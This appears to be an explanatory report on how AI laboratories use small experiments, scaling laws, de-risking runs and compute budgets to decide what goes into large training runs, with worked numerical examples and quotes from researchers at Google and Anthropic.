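# What AI researchers say about which research decisions need large-scale training runs

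## What is a large-scale run, and who has said when one is needed?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their abilities through training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve. The companies that build them train many models that nobody outside ever uses. Researchers try an idea on a small model and use the result to decide whether to run a bigger test. Occasionally, a company commits a large part of its chips, for months, to one model that it plans to sell.

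Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a big run from small tests. The answer affects how closely a company or university with few chips can follow the leaders. It also affects how much faster AI research would go if AI systems took over designing and coding experiments, since the extra labour would add no chips. Most of the evidence comes from current and former employees of AI companies, who can share only part of what they know.

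### Training runs and how to count them

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software measures how wrong the predictions were, called the loss, and changes every parameter (adjustable number in the model) slightly to lower it. A training run is the whole process, from random parameters to a usable model.

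A frontier run uses the most computing power of any training run at the time, or close to it. Such runs last for months. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development with public data, found that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and gives economic reasons to think that anything over about nine months is too long. A developer therefore gets very few attempts, and cannot repeat a frontier run forty times with different settings as it could with a small model.

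The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Chips and prices change from year to year, and a count of operations lets one compare a run of 2020 with a run of 2025. Where a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of training text, anyone can work the count out. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the correction:

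FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text, so by this formula its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same number in its table of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Most leading companies no longer publish those inputs, and outsiders then go by the hardware:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

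Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $490 million, but warns that the estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. An H100 peaks at just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 246 million hours at full speed would give about 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶, which implies a utilisation a little under 60%. For two Chinese developers using a chip with slower memory and connections, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed between 15% and 35% for pretraining, a range wide enough to change a compute estimate by a factor of two.

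When a developer doesn't disclose its training text or hardware, Epoch AI estimates the computing power used from the model's test scores. On models of known size, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They are precise enough to distinguish a run of 10²⁵ operations from one of 10²⁶, but not to rank two models of similar size.

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes a model's behaviour and skills. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then new reinforcement-learning methods produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As a rough illustration,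 Epoch AI suggests that $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match what had taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. It concludes that GPT-5 probably used less computing power in training than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Since 2024, "a large run" can mean a large pretraining run, a large reinforcement-learning run, or the two combined.

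### Experiments and the final run

The final run is the large run that produces the model a laboratory intends to release or build on. Denain and Wu describe it as only the last step of a long exploration, in which companies test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. FLOP estimates for named models cover only the final run, so one model can cost more to develop than another even if its final run is smaller. Epoch AI thinks this was likely the case for GPT-5.

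The exploration includes runs of very different sizes. A small-scale experiment uses a small fraction of the final run's computing power, often under one percent. A de-risking run is medium or large and is meant to expose faults and test predictions before the final run starts. There is no official boundary between the two, and researchers may use "experiments" to mean either.

If a company uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the computing power that went into the larger one. Epoch AI raises this question but does not answer it.

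### Scaling laws and compute multipliers

Small experiments are informative about large runs mainly because the loss falls in a regular way as training grows. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power that went into training it. In its simplest form, with computing power C as the only input:

L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−b)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to training runs. The exponent b sets how steeply the loss falls. If b were 0.2, halving the part of the loss above L∞ would take 2⁵, or 32, times as much computing power. A laboratory can train a few small models, fit the curve, and use it to predict the loss of a model it has not yet trained.

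Researchers also need to compare training methods. They use the compute multiplier, which is how many times more computing power the old method would need to match the new one:

compute multiplier = C(old method) ÷ C(new method), at equal performance

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put this in money terms in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can spend $5 million to get a score on a coding task that used to cost $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds such improvements, often around 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x.

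A small experiment can measure a multiplier that will hold in the final run if the loss curves of the old and new methods have the same floor and the same exponent b, and differ only in a. Setting the losses equal then gives a multiplier of (a_old / a_new)^(1/b), which does not depend on C and so is the same at every scale. If the exponents differ, the multiplier depends on C and grows or shrinks with the size of the run.

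Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the multiplier as a function of computing power, f(C). They tested several language-model designs and found that some multipliers change with scale and others barely do. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one, the LSTM, after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's computing power to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But when they compared a modern Transformer with one stripped of most improvements made since 2017, the multiplier stayed almost the same as scale increased. The largest Transformer they tested had 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 has more than ten thousand times as many, so it remains unclear how often multipliers depend on scale at the sizes companies care about.

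"Compute multiplier" has recently taken on another meaning. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI systems research problems, let them choose the experiments, and compared the computing power they used with what human experts needed to reach the same score. They call this ratio a compute multiplier and report 2.3x for the best system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5. It measures skill at choosing experiments, which researchers call research taste, so it isn't comparable to Amodei's multiplier, which measures a training method.

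### Small compared with what?

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by the usual estimate. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (2023), based on hardware and training time, and grades that figure as low-precision. This increase roughly fits OpenAI's practice, up to GPT-4, of scaling by about 100 times per generation. The table compares the GPT series with Grok 4. Its GPT-2 figure, about 10²¹ FLOP, comes from *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, which says that 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to repeat GPT-2's entire training a million times.

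| Model | Year | Final run, FLOP (estimate) | Share of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10²¹ | 0.0002% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

A thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4 is 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That would count as a small experiment at a leading laboratory today, but it is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

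Training compute for frontier language models has grown fairly steadily since 2020, by about fivefold a year and some 10,000 times in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a frontier run uses one percent as much compute as the newest frontier runs after just under three years, and a thousandth as much after a little over four. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates the trend to models with 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing. In that case, a run with a thousandth of the compute of a 2030 frontier run would be as large as a frontier run of the mid-2020s.

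"Large" can be relative or absolute. Epoch AI uses the relative sense when it defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute on the day of their release. The absolute sense is a fixed number of operations, such as the 10²³ FLOP that Epoch AI sets for "large-scale" models or the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. More models pass a fixed threshold every year. The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

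A claim that some question "needs a large run" can refer to an absolute or a relative need, and speakers rarely make clear which they mean. If a behaviour appears only in models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, the need is absolute and becomes easier to meet as chips accumulate. A laboratory that wants to know whether its fitted curve still holds at ten times the compute of any previous training run has a relative need, which grows with the frontier.

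For the newest models, even the size of the largest run is uncertain. *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (PC Gamer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026, its first run on more than 100,000 chips. The hardware formula also needs the run's duration and the chips' utilisation, which he did not give. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size either. No public FLOP estimate for Astra or the other closed frontier models of 2026 had been found by that autumn, and in September Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Given the projection of 30 models above 10²⁶, that probably reflects limited disclosure more than a halt in growth.

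### Who has spoken, and how far to trust them

There are four kinds of evidence on when researchers need large runs, and some are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anonymous interview studies are the most direct. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed five current or past employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, and Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers open-ended questions about automating their work. People who make public statements under their own names, as Amodei did in his essay and Brockman in his interview, risk their reputations but usually have a purpose in speaking. Technical reports and academic experiments give numbers that others can try to reproduce, though most of the academic experiments are small. Spending data provide indirect evidence. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took between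 10% and 23% of research computing budgets at three companies.

Secrecy limits all of these except the academic work. Employees owe their companies confidentiality, and the details that would settle most disputes (how large the experiments were, and which promising ideas failed when the company scaled them up) are trade secrets. Laboratories have also been publishing less of their research, which worries the Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, according to a June 2026 report in The Information.

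Financial interests can push these claims in either direction. A company raising billions for chips gains if investors believe that only enormous runs will do, and Nvidia, whose chief executive publicised Astra's chip count, sells the chips. Amodei's remarks on multipliers come from an essay that argues for restricting chip exports to China. A challenger gains from looking frugal. When the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for training a model for $5.58 million, Bank of America called the figure misleading because it omitted research and experiments, as PYMNTS reported in January 2025. DeepSeek had stated that omission plainly in its technical report, but much of the coverage left it out. These interests don't make the statements false, but a claim carries more weight when it runs against the interest of the speaker's employer.

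The speakers are also unrepresentative of AI researchers. The two interview studies cover only thirteen people in a field of thousands, and when a study keeps its interviewees anonymous, readers can't tell whether they have worked on a frontier run or only heard colleagues talk about one. Podcast guests tend to be senior or well known. Former employees speak more freely, but the practices they describe may since have changed.

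The biggest weakness of these statements may be their age. The Forethought interviews took place six months before reasoning models changed the balance between pretraining and post-training. A researcher who said in 2023 that a question needed a frontier run meant something like GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab with a million H100-equivalent chips could do dozens of runs of that size at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

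## How do laboratories decide what goes into a large run?

Because a developer gets so few attempts at a frontier run, the team settles the main choices beforehand. These are the model's architecture (how its parts connect), the mix of training data, the rule that updates the parameters, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update). Researchers who have talked about this describe roughly the same procedure. They first try an idea on a small model. If it helps, they try it at several larger sizes, fit a curve through the results, and compare that curve with the one for the existing method, the baseline. They then combine the change with others that did well and test the combination in a de-risking run before committing to the final run.

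Nobody has publicly described the whole procedure. This account combines statements by a handful of people at two companies, so other developers may work differently. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer help lead Google's Gemini project, and Sebastian Borgeaud leads its pretraining. Sholto Douglas, who also worked on Gemini, described the work in 2024 and has since left Google. Ted Moskovitz runs a team at Anthropic.

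### From an idea to a cheap test

Laboratories have more ideas than they can test. Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that many researchers keep long lists of things to try, and that the hard part is choosing among them with poor information. He said good research often starts from a known problem with the models, and some of those problems appear only when a team trains a larger model than before. Researchers therefore get many of the questions for their next small runs from large ones.

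Researchers want the first test to be fast. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2025, Shazeer said that on an ideal day he wakes up with an idea, writes the code, and has initial results before the day is over. He thought this was achievable at small scale if researchers had a simple codebase to copy and alter, and some baseline results for comparison. Dean estimated that such an experiment takes an hour or two. The researcher then decides only whether the idea deserves more computing power, based on a few numbers from a model far smaller than the one the company will sell.

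Dean said his colleagues never try combining most changes with others, because the first experiment didn't work well or didn't look promising next to the baseline. But it is hard to tell why a change did badly. The idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the change may need a different learning rate from the one that suited the old method. Douglas thought most people would be surprised by how much of the job is working out why something failed. According to Shazeer, most bugs do nothing, some make the model worse, and some make it better, in which case the team has discovered something by accident.

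Douglas also thought that the best researchers stood out by how quickly they went through this cycle at small scale. Large shared codebases slow it down. He had heard that Alec Radford, who did much of the pioneering work at OpenAI, mostly worked in a notebook (a simple tool for running code piece by piece) while someone else turned the results into production software.

Dean gave a similar description more recently, in a 2026 conversation around Google's I/O conference, published as The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. He said that many people on Gemini run small-scale experiments and present the results, and that promising ones may then go forward in combination with something else. He said they work this way because research chips are limited. Shazeer said in the same conversation that experimental results are a good way to get people to agree.

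AI systems are taking over some of the work in this step. In a December 2025 interview on the MAD Podcast, excerpted in TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, Borgeaud said that researchers spend much of their day running experiments, monitoring them and collecting results, and that he expected AI agents to speed this up within a year. He considered forming hypotheses and designing new experiments the interesting part. Dean said in 2025 that AI systems could explore ideas for algorithms, but that people would decide which changes entered the core code.

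### Testing at several sizes

Researchers try an idea that survives the first test on bigger models. Douglas called this proving an idea out at different points in scale, and compared it to a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI had fitted a smooth curve to the performance of a series of smaller models and used it to estimate how the final model would perform. Researchers fit the same kind of scaling law for a proposed change and extend it to the size of the run they are planning.

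Douglas said this gives little certainty. He said the trend had held very well for some architectures and changes, but researchers never know in advance that it will, and things that help at small scale can hurt at large scale. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that behind every smooth published curve are other lines that flattened out. Researchers then have to guess, from trend lines and intuition, which of the changes that helped a small model will matter in a large one.

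Simple arithmetic shows how a change can look bad in small tests and still be worth adopting. Let C be the computing power of a run, in units of the smallest run, so that C = 10,000 is a final run ten thousand times larger. To keep the sums short, assume the loss has no floor. The numbers are invented:

baseline loss = 1.00 · C^(−0.10)

variant loss = 1.03 · C^(−0.11)

The variant starts with a 3% higher loss, but its loss falls slightly faster as C grows. The ratio of its loss to the other method's is 1.03 · C^(−0.01). The losses are equal when this ratio is 1, which requires C^0.01 = 1.03, or C = 1.03^100 ≈ 19.

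The baseline would need 1.03^(−10) · C^1.1 units of compute to match a variant trained with C units. Dividing by C gives a compute multiplier of about 0.74 · C^0.1, which rises with the size of the run.

| C | Baseline loss | Variant loss | Variant against baseline | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.030 | 3.0% worse | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.7% worse | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.621 | 1.6% better | 1.18 |
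| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.482 | 3.9% better | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.374 | 6.1% better | 1.87 |

A researcher who trains models only at C = 1 and C = 10 finds that the variant is 3.0% worse than the baseline at the first size and 0.7% worse at the second. Anyone who extends that trend to the final run will predict a gain equivalent to nearly doubling the computing power. But if the variant's true exponent is 0.10, the same as the baseline's, the variant stays 3% worse at every size. Its multiplier is then 0.74 throughout, so using it in the final run would waste about a quarter of the computing power.

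The reverse case is more dangerous because the variant looks good in small tests. Suppose its loss is 0.97 · C^(−0.09). It beats the baseline by 3% at the smallest size, falls behind at about C = 21, and is 6% worse at C = 10,000, where its multiplier is 0.54. A team that picked it based on the smallest runs would waste almost half the compute in its final run.

In all these cases, the researcher needs to measure the slope, which the exponent sets, because a result at any single small size is weak evidence of which method will perform best at large scale.

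### How precisely can a small run measure a slope?

The exponents in the example differ by only 0.01, and the same recipe gives a slightly different loss each time it starts from different random parameters. Suppose the loss varies by about 0.5% from run to run. If the researcher trains each method once at C = 1 and once at C = 10, the estimated difference in exponents is 0.010, with a standard error of about 0.004. This suggests that the variant's slope is steeper, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. At C = 10,000, the multiplier ranges from 1.3 to 2.7 within one standard error.

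A researcher can narrow the range to roughly 1.6 to 2.2 either by training each method four times at each of the two sizes, which takes 88 units of computing power, or by training each method once at C = 1 and once at C = 100, which takes 202. Repeats are the better choice if the researcher trusts that the curve keeps its shape, because they use less computing power. A researcher who doubts this should use the larger runs, which shorten the distance over which the forecast has to hold from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. None of the accounts gives the number of repeats or sizes a laboratory normally uses.

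Measuring a slope for every idea would take too much compute. Testing 1,000 ideas once each at C = 1 uses 1,000 units, a tenth of the final run in the example. Testing each of them at C = 1, 10 and 100 uses 111,000 units, or about eleven final runs. A laboratory therefore has to screen most ideas at one small size and measure slopes only for those that pass. That first screen will tend to reject changes like the variant in the table, which do worse at small scale but better at large scale. Laboratories rarely retest rejected ideas at scale, so it is unknown how many good ones they lose this way. Researchers can partly compensate by judging which kinds of change ought to matter more in bigger models, which is one use of the intuition Douglas described.

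Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works on this problem. Its leader, Moskovitz, spoke at the Research and Applied AI Summit in London in June 2026, and the host wrote up the talk in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Moskovitz said that controlled experiments are hard to run because too many variables change at once, and that the skill he values most is knowing what can and can't be concluded from an experiment. The team weighs the cost of an experiment against how much the answer would help make Anthropic's model, Claude, smarter, and drops questions that are merely interesting. Results that pass go to the people who decide on the large training runs. In the host's paraphrase, the purpose is to cut uncertainty before committing the compute.

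Suppose the team in this example thinks the variant's exponent is equally likely to be 0.11 or 0.10. If it adopts the variant untested, it has an even chance of wasting a quarter of the final run's compute, or about 13% on average. Training both methods once at C = 100 uses 2% of the final run's compute. At that size the two possibilities differ by more than 4% in loss, which is easy to see against noise of 0.5%, so the test is clearly worth running. If a change could alter the final run by only half a percent, a 2% test would use more compute than it could save, even if it gave a perfect answer, unless the result also applied to later models.

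### Comparing with the baseline

A new method will look better than it is if a researcher spends a week adjusting its settings and leaves the old method's settings alone. The two runs also have to differ only in the change under test, which used to be harder at Google. Its older training systems were asynchronous. Each machine updated the model whenever it finished its share of the work, so the result depended on the machines' timing. Shazeer recalled that an experiment's outcome could depend on whether a web crawler was running on the same machine. Google later moved to synchronous training on its own chips, TPUs, in which all the machines finish a step before the next one starts. Shazeer was happier with this because he could repeat an experiment and get the same result. Dean, who likes asynchrony because it makes scaling easier, suggested logging the order of updates so that a run could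 be replayed. Shazeer replied that this would help with finding bugs but might not allow a fair comparison between two runs.

Researchers also need to decide what "better" means. Pretraining loss is easy to measure, but customers care about whether the model can write working code. According to Summify's machine-written summary of Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), Nick Joseph, who holds that position, wanted evaluations that measure the capability people want, have little noise, and run quickly. These requirements conflict. A long coding task measures a capability people want, but it is slow, and a small model may fail it so completely that the results don't show whether a change helped.

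The Gemini team seems to have met the same difficulty. According to an attendee's published notes from a question session held after Gemini 3 came out, Dean said that when the model scores almost zero on a benchmark, improving the score is probably hard, and that scores between 5% and 30% are a comfortable range to work in. The team also revises its internal benchmarks from one iteration to the next, according to the notes, because models may learn the answers to public ones. Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Gemini, said in the 2026 conversation that evaluation was surprisingly difficult and that the community had underrated the problem.

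The evidence for a change is often indirect. Researchers measure loss or a proxy test on a small model and trust that an improvement there will lead to a better product after the final run and post-training. According to one summary of his interview, Borgeaud asked that evaluations predict both how the large model will perform and how it will do after later stages of training. This is demanding, because researchers can check those predictions only against models they have already finished.

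### Combining changes that work alone

The final run combines many changes that have each beaten the baseline alone. Shazeer described a separate stage of research in which the team stacks these improvements and checks that they work together and at large scale. Dean said that teams first scale up promising changes one by one, then bundle the ones that still look good and run the bundle. Sometimes the bundle doesn't work very well, and they have to find out why. He gave the hypothetical example of a new way of handling video data that interacts badly with a new rule for updating the parameters, though neither caused trouble alone.

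The interviewer asked how often changes fail to stack, and Shazeer answered "50% of the time." He was speaking off the cuff and didn't say whether he meant half of the bundles or half of the individual changes. Even as a rough figure, 50% is high, because these changes had already passed tests on their own. If half of the individual changes fail, stacking twenty improvements of 5% each would give a total improvement of a factor of 1.6 instead of the planned 2.7.

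Small gains are worth combining because they multiply. According to the attendee's notes, Dean said that Gemini 3's innovations came from many small ideas, each contributing perhaps 3%, 5% or 8%, and that the team ran many small-scale experiments and ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. The notes are an unofficial record of spoken answers and don't specify what the percentages measure. If they refer to computing power, thirty gains of 5% would multiply to a factor of about 4.3. Koray Kavukcuoglu, another leader of the Gemini project, said in 2026 that current models aren't much bigger than those of three or four years earlier but are far more capable, which would fit with many combined improvements. The edited transcript of his remarks puts at least one joke under two different names, so the attribution to him is a little uncertain.

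Gains this small are hard to detect. With the baseline's exponent of 0.10, a change that saves 5% of computing power lowers the loss by only about 0.5%. If two runs of the same recipe also differ by about 0.5%, a single comparison can't distinguish the improvement from luck, and a researcher would need about eight runs of each method to be reasonably confident. Dean said that a typical small experiment takes an hour or two, so eight runs are practical at that size, but they may not be at a hundred times the size. Changes whose effect is the same at every scale are therefore the easiest to confirm with small runs, and for a 5% change, a laboratory may not be able to do enough large runs to measure the slope.

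Some changes also compete with each other. According to the attendee's notes, Dean described pretraining data as a zero-sum game in which the team has to balance types and sources of data. In a run of fixed size, more text in one language leaves less room for another language or for medical text. If a researcher shows that extra medical data improves medical answers, the team still needs to know what gets worse when other data is reduced to make room. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google DeepMind and hosted the 2026 conversation, remarked that adding a capability to a single model often means making up for losses elsewhere.

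### The complexity budget

Laboratories leave some changes out of a large run, even when they pass every test, because they add too much complexity. In TeamDay's excerpts, Borgeaud describes good research taste partly as being "allergic to complexity." He says his team can add only so much complexity and take on only so much research risk before things go bad. It often chooses a simpler version of an idea that performs slightly worse than the best one. Shazeer had made a similar point in 2025, saying that complexity in the code or the algorithm slows things down and adds risk.

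One reason to limit the number of changes is that their risks add up. Suppose each new change has a 2% chance of causing a serious problem that no small test revealed. The chance of at least one such problem is about 18% with ten changes and about 45% with thirty. Any two changes might also interact, and thirty changes form 435 pairs, too many to test at a useful size, while ten form only 45. Dropping the least valuable changes therefore removes a lot of risk while giving up only a small part of the gain. It also leaves fewer possible causes to check if something goes wrong in the large run.

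The other reason concerns later work. Borgeaud had 150 to 200 people working day to day on pretraining, covering data, the model, infrastructure and evaluation, and he called coordinating them quite complicated. An addition that makes the code harder for everyone else to modify may slow all of them down. One researcher's change could produce a 3% gain but easily reduce the rest of the team's progress by more than 3%. The original experiment doesn't capture this slowdown because it measures only the effect on the model.

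Borgeaud and Shazeer do not say who decides how much complexity is too much, or how they measure it. Shazeer admitted that every researcher wants their own invention in the model, though he added that the team had been working together quite well. Everyone can see how much a change improves the loss, but how much difficulty its complexity will add is a judgement, so the decision probably depends on the standing and experience of the people who make it. A laboratory that has done several large runs should also have an advantage here over one that has only read about them, because it has seen which kinds of complexity cause trouble.

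### The last test and the final run

Before the final run, the team can test the whole recipe in a run at a substantial fraction of full size. OpenAI staff have said that they made several large "de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5. Dean and Shazeer don't use that term, but they describe periodic runs that check whether all the accepted changes work together at scale. The team compares the run's results with what the fitted curve predicted, then decides whether to go ahead with the recipe, change it, or delay.

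In the worked example, a team that trusts the variant's steeper slope predicts a loss of 0.482 at C = 1,000. If the exponent is really 0.10, the run will produce 0.516, 7% worse and far outside the noise. The test uses a tenth of the final run's compute and catches the mistake before the team uses the rest. It will also catch many problems unrelated to the slope, but it can't by itself identify the cause, because the test run contains every change at once.

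The fitted curve predicts the result the run should reach, and without that prediction the team might not notice a problem. Shazeer said that the trouble with scaling is not knowing what is going wrong. It might be bad data, or quantisation (storing numbers with fewer digits to save computing power) pushed too far, and Dean joked about a single faulty machine corrupting the updates. Each of these makes the model only slightly worse. Because neural networks tolerate errors well, a model trained with several of them will still work, and a team with nothing to compare it with could mistake its performance for the best the recipe could do.

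Even after a successful de-risking run, at C = 1,000 the final run is still ten times larger, and some faults appear only near full scale. The team also has to choose the size of the final run, and the chips that run uses are unavailable for research until it ends. Douglas said every pretraining team has to make a strategic decision about how much computing power to give to research and how much to scaling up the last best thing it found. In 2024 he guessed that Gemini's research would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. That is an elasticity of about 0.7 (10^0.7 ≈ 5), though his interviewer called it 0.5. If his guess was right, chips were a tight constraint on research, which would argue for giving experiments a larger share.

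Douglas said that laboratories have to keep making large runs because a team that only optimised small models could keep finding more efficient methods without realising that they don't scale. Large runs also give researchers information they can't get otherwise, including about properties that emerge only with size. The results of the final run become the new baseline, and researchers add the problems it exposed to their lists of things to work on next.

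## How much of the research is done on small models?

Whether laboratories do most of their research on small models depends on the measure. Most ideas start as small tests, but the share of research done on small models can be very different when measured by experiments, researchers' hours or computing power.

Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 experiments that each use 0.01% of the computing power of its final training run, 100 that each use 0.5%, and 5 that each use 10%. These numbers are invented.

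| Runs | Number | Share of all experiments | Compute used | Share of experimental compute | Share of total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of final run | 5,000 | 98% | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.5% of final run | 100 | 2% | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 10% of final run | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| Final run | 1 | – | 1.0 | – | 40% |

Experiments use 1.5 of the 2.5 units of compute, or 60%. A researcher at this laboratory could truthfully say that 98% of its experiments are tiny, even though those runs use only a fifth of its total compute. The shares also depend on the definition of "small". If it means anything under 1% of the final run, the 0.5% runs also qualify, and small runs make up 99.9% of experiments and two-thirds of experimental compute.

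Researchers' time need not follow either of these. If each tiny experiment takes one person half a day, each 0.5% run takes one person a week, and each 10% run occupies twenty people for thirty working days, then the tiny experiments take 42% of the time spent on experiments and the five large ones take half. No laboratory seems to have published figures of this kind. People who say most of their work is small rarely specify which measure they mean, and they may be thinking of how they spend their own days.

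### What the logs of real projects show

The closest real counterpart to the table comes from Kyutai, the French lab that built Moshi, a spoken-conversation model. Kyutai gave its training logs to outside researchers, and López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,534 runs in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. They measured each run in GPU-time, the number of GPUs multiplied by the run's duration. Runs under one GPU-day were 42% of the runs and used negligible compute. Runs over about one GPU-month were 13% of the runs and used 89% of the compute. Nineteen runs, each over three GPU-years, used 30% of the compute.

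Some of these runs were about as large as a final run. By the paper's figures, pretraining the released version of Moshi's main model took about five GPU-years. Runs of more than five GPU-years used 43% of all the compute spent on pretraining that model, so there were at most eleven of them. The team therefore seems to have trained its main model at or near full size several times, and those few runs used far more compute than the hundreds of quick tests. The logs show many short runs on few chips early in the project and most of the compute being used later, so a researcher's answer to this question would have depended on the stage of the project.

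The logs contain 1,472 failed runs, which taught the team little. They made up 42% of all runs but used about a tenth of the compute. Eighty ablation runs used about as much compute, and 13 of them took more than a GPU-year each.

Kyutai is far smaller than OpenAI or Google, and Moshi was an unusual project, since nobody had built a model quite like it. But larger computing clusters show the same split between the number of jobs and the compute they use. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers two clusters that Meta's researchers share. More than 90% of jobs ran on less than one server and used under 10% of GPU time, while jobs on 256 or more GPUs used 66% of the time on one cluster and 52% on the other. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models, where jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3%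 of all jobs and used 73.3% of GPU time.

These cluster figures include final runs as well as experiments, and a single run may appear as many jobs. On Meta's clusters, a job on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before something failed. At that rate, a month-long run of that size would stop about ninety times, and the logs might record each restart as a new job. Large experiments may therefore be even rarer than large jobs.

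A job that is large on one of these clusters can be tiny at a frontier laboratory. A week-long job on 256 GPUs uses about 43,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 imply a final run of very roughly 185 million GPU-hours, so the week-long job would be about 0.02% of it, close to the smallest size in the table above. The cluster data show that a few jobs use most of the compute, but not how large those jobs were relative to a frontier run.

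### How much goes to final runs

Most developers don't publish logs, so outsiders have estimated how much they spend on final runs and treated the rest as experiments and other research. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's 2024 spending, using press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which put the full cost of research compute in 2024 at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion for research and development.

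Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced from about the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2025. GPT-4.5's was the most expensive. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million. The estimates for all the final runs add up to about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total.

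This result doesn't depend much on the weakest assumptions. If OpenAI spread its research costs over one year instead of two, the total falls to $4 billion and the share of final runs rises to 12%. With three years, the share falls to 8%. The cost of GPT-4.5 matters more. At the top of every range, its run would have cost $1.2 billion, which is still only 24% of the total. The spending documents are a bigger concern because they date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter of that year.

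Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The accounts gave the total, so Denain and Wu only had to estimate spending on the final runs. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, converted FLOP into dollars using assumed chip prices and utilisation, and ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how uncertain the result was.

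They estimated that final runs made up 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax had spent and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai had spent. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models' final runs would lower the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's disclosure covers only the computing it bought from other companies, so any research on its own machines would lower its share of final runs.

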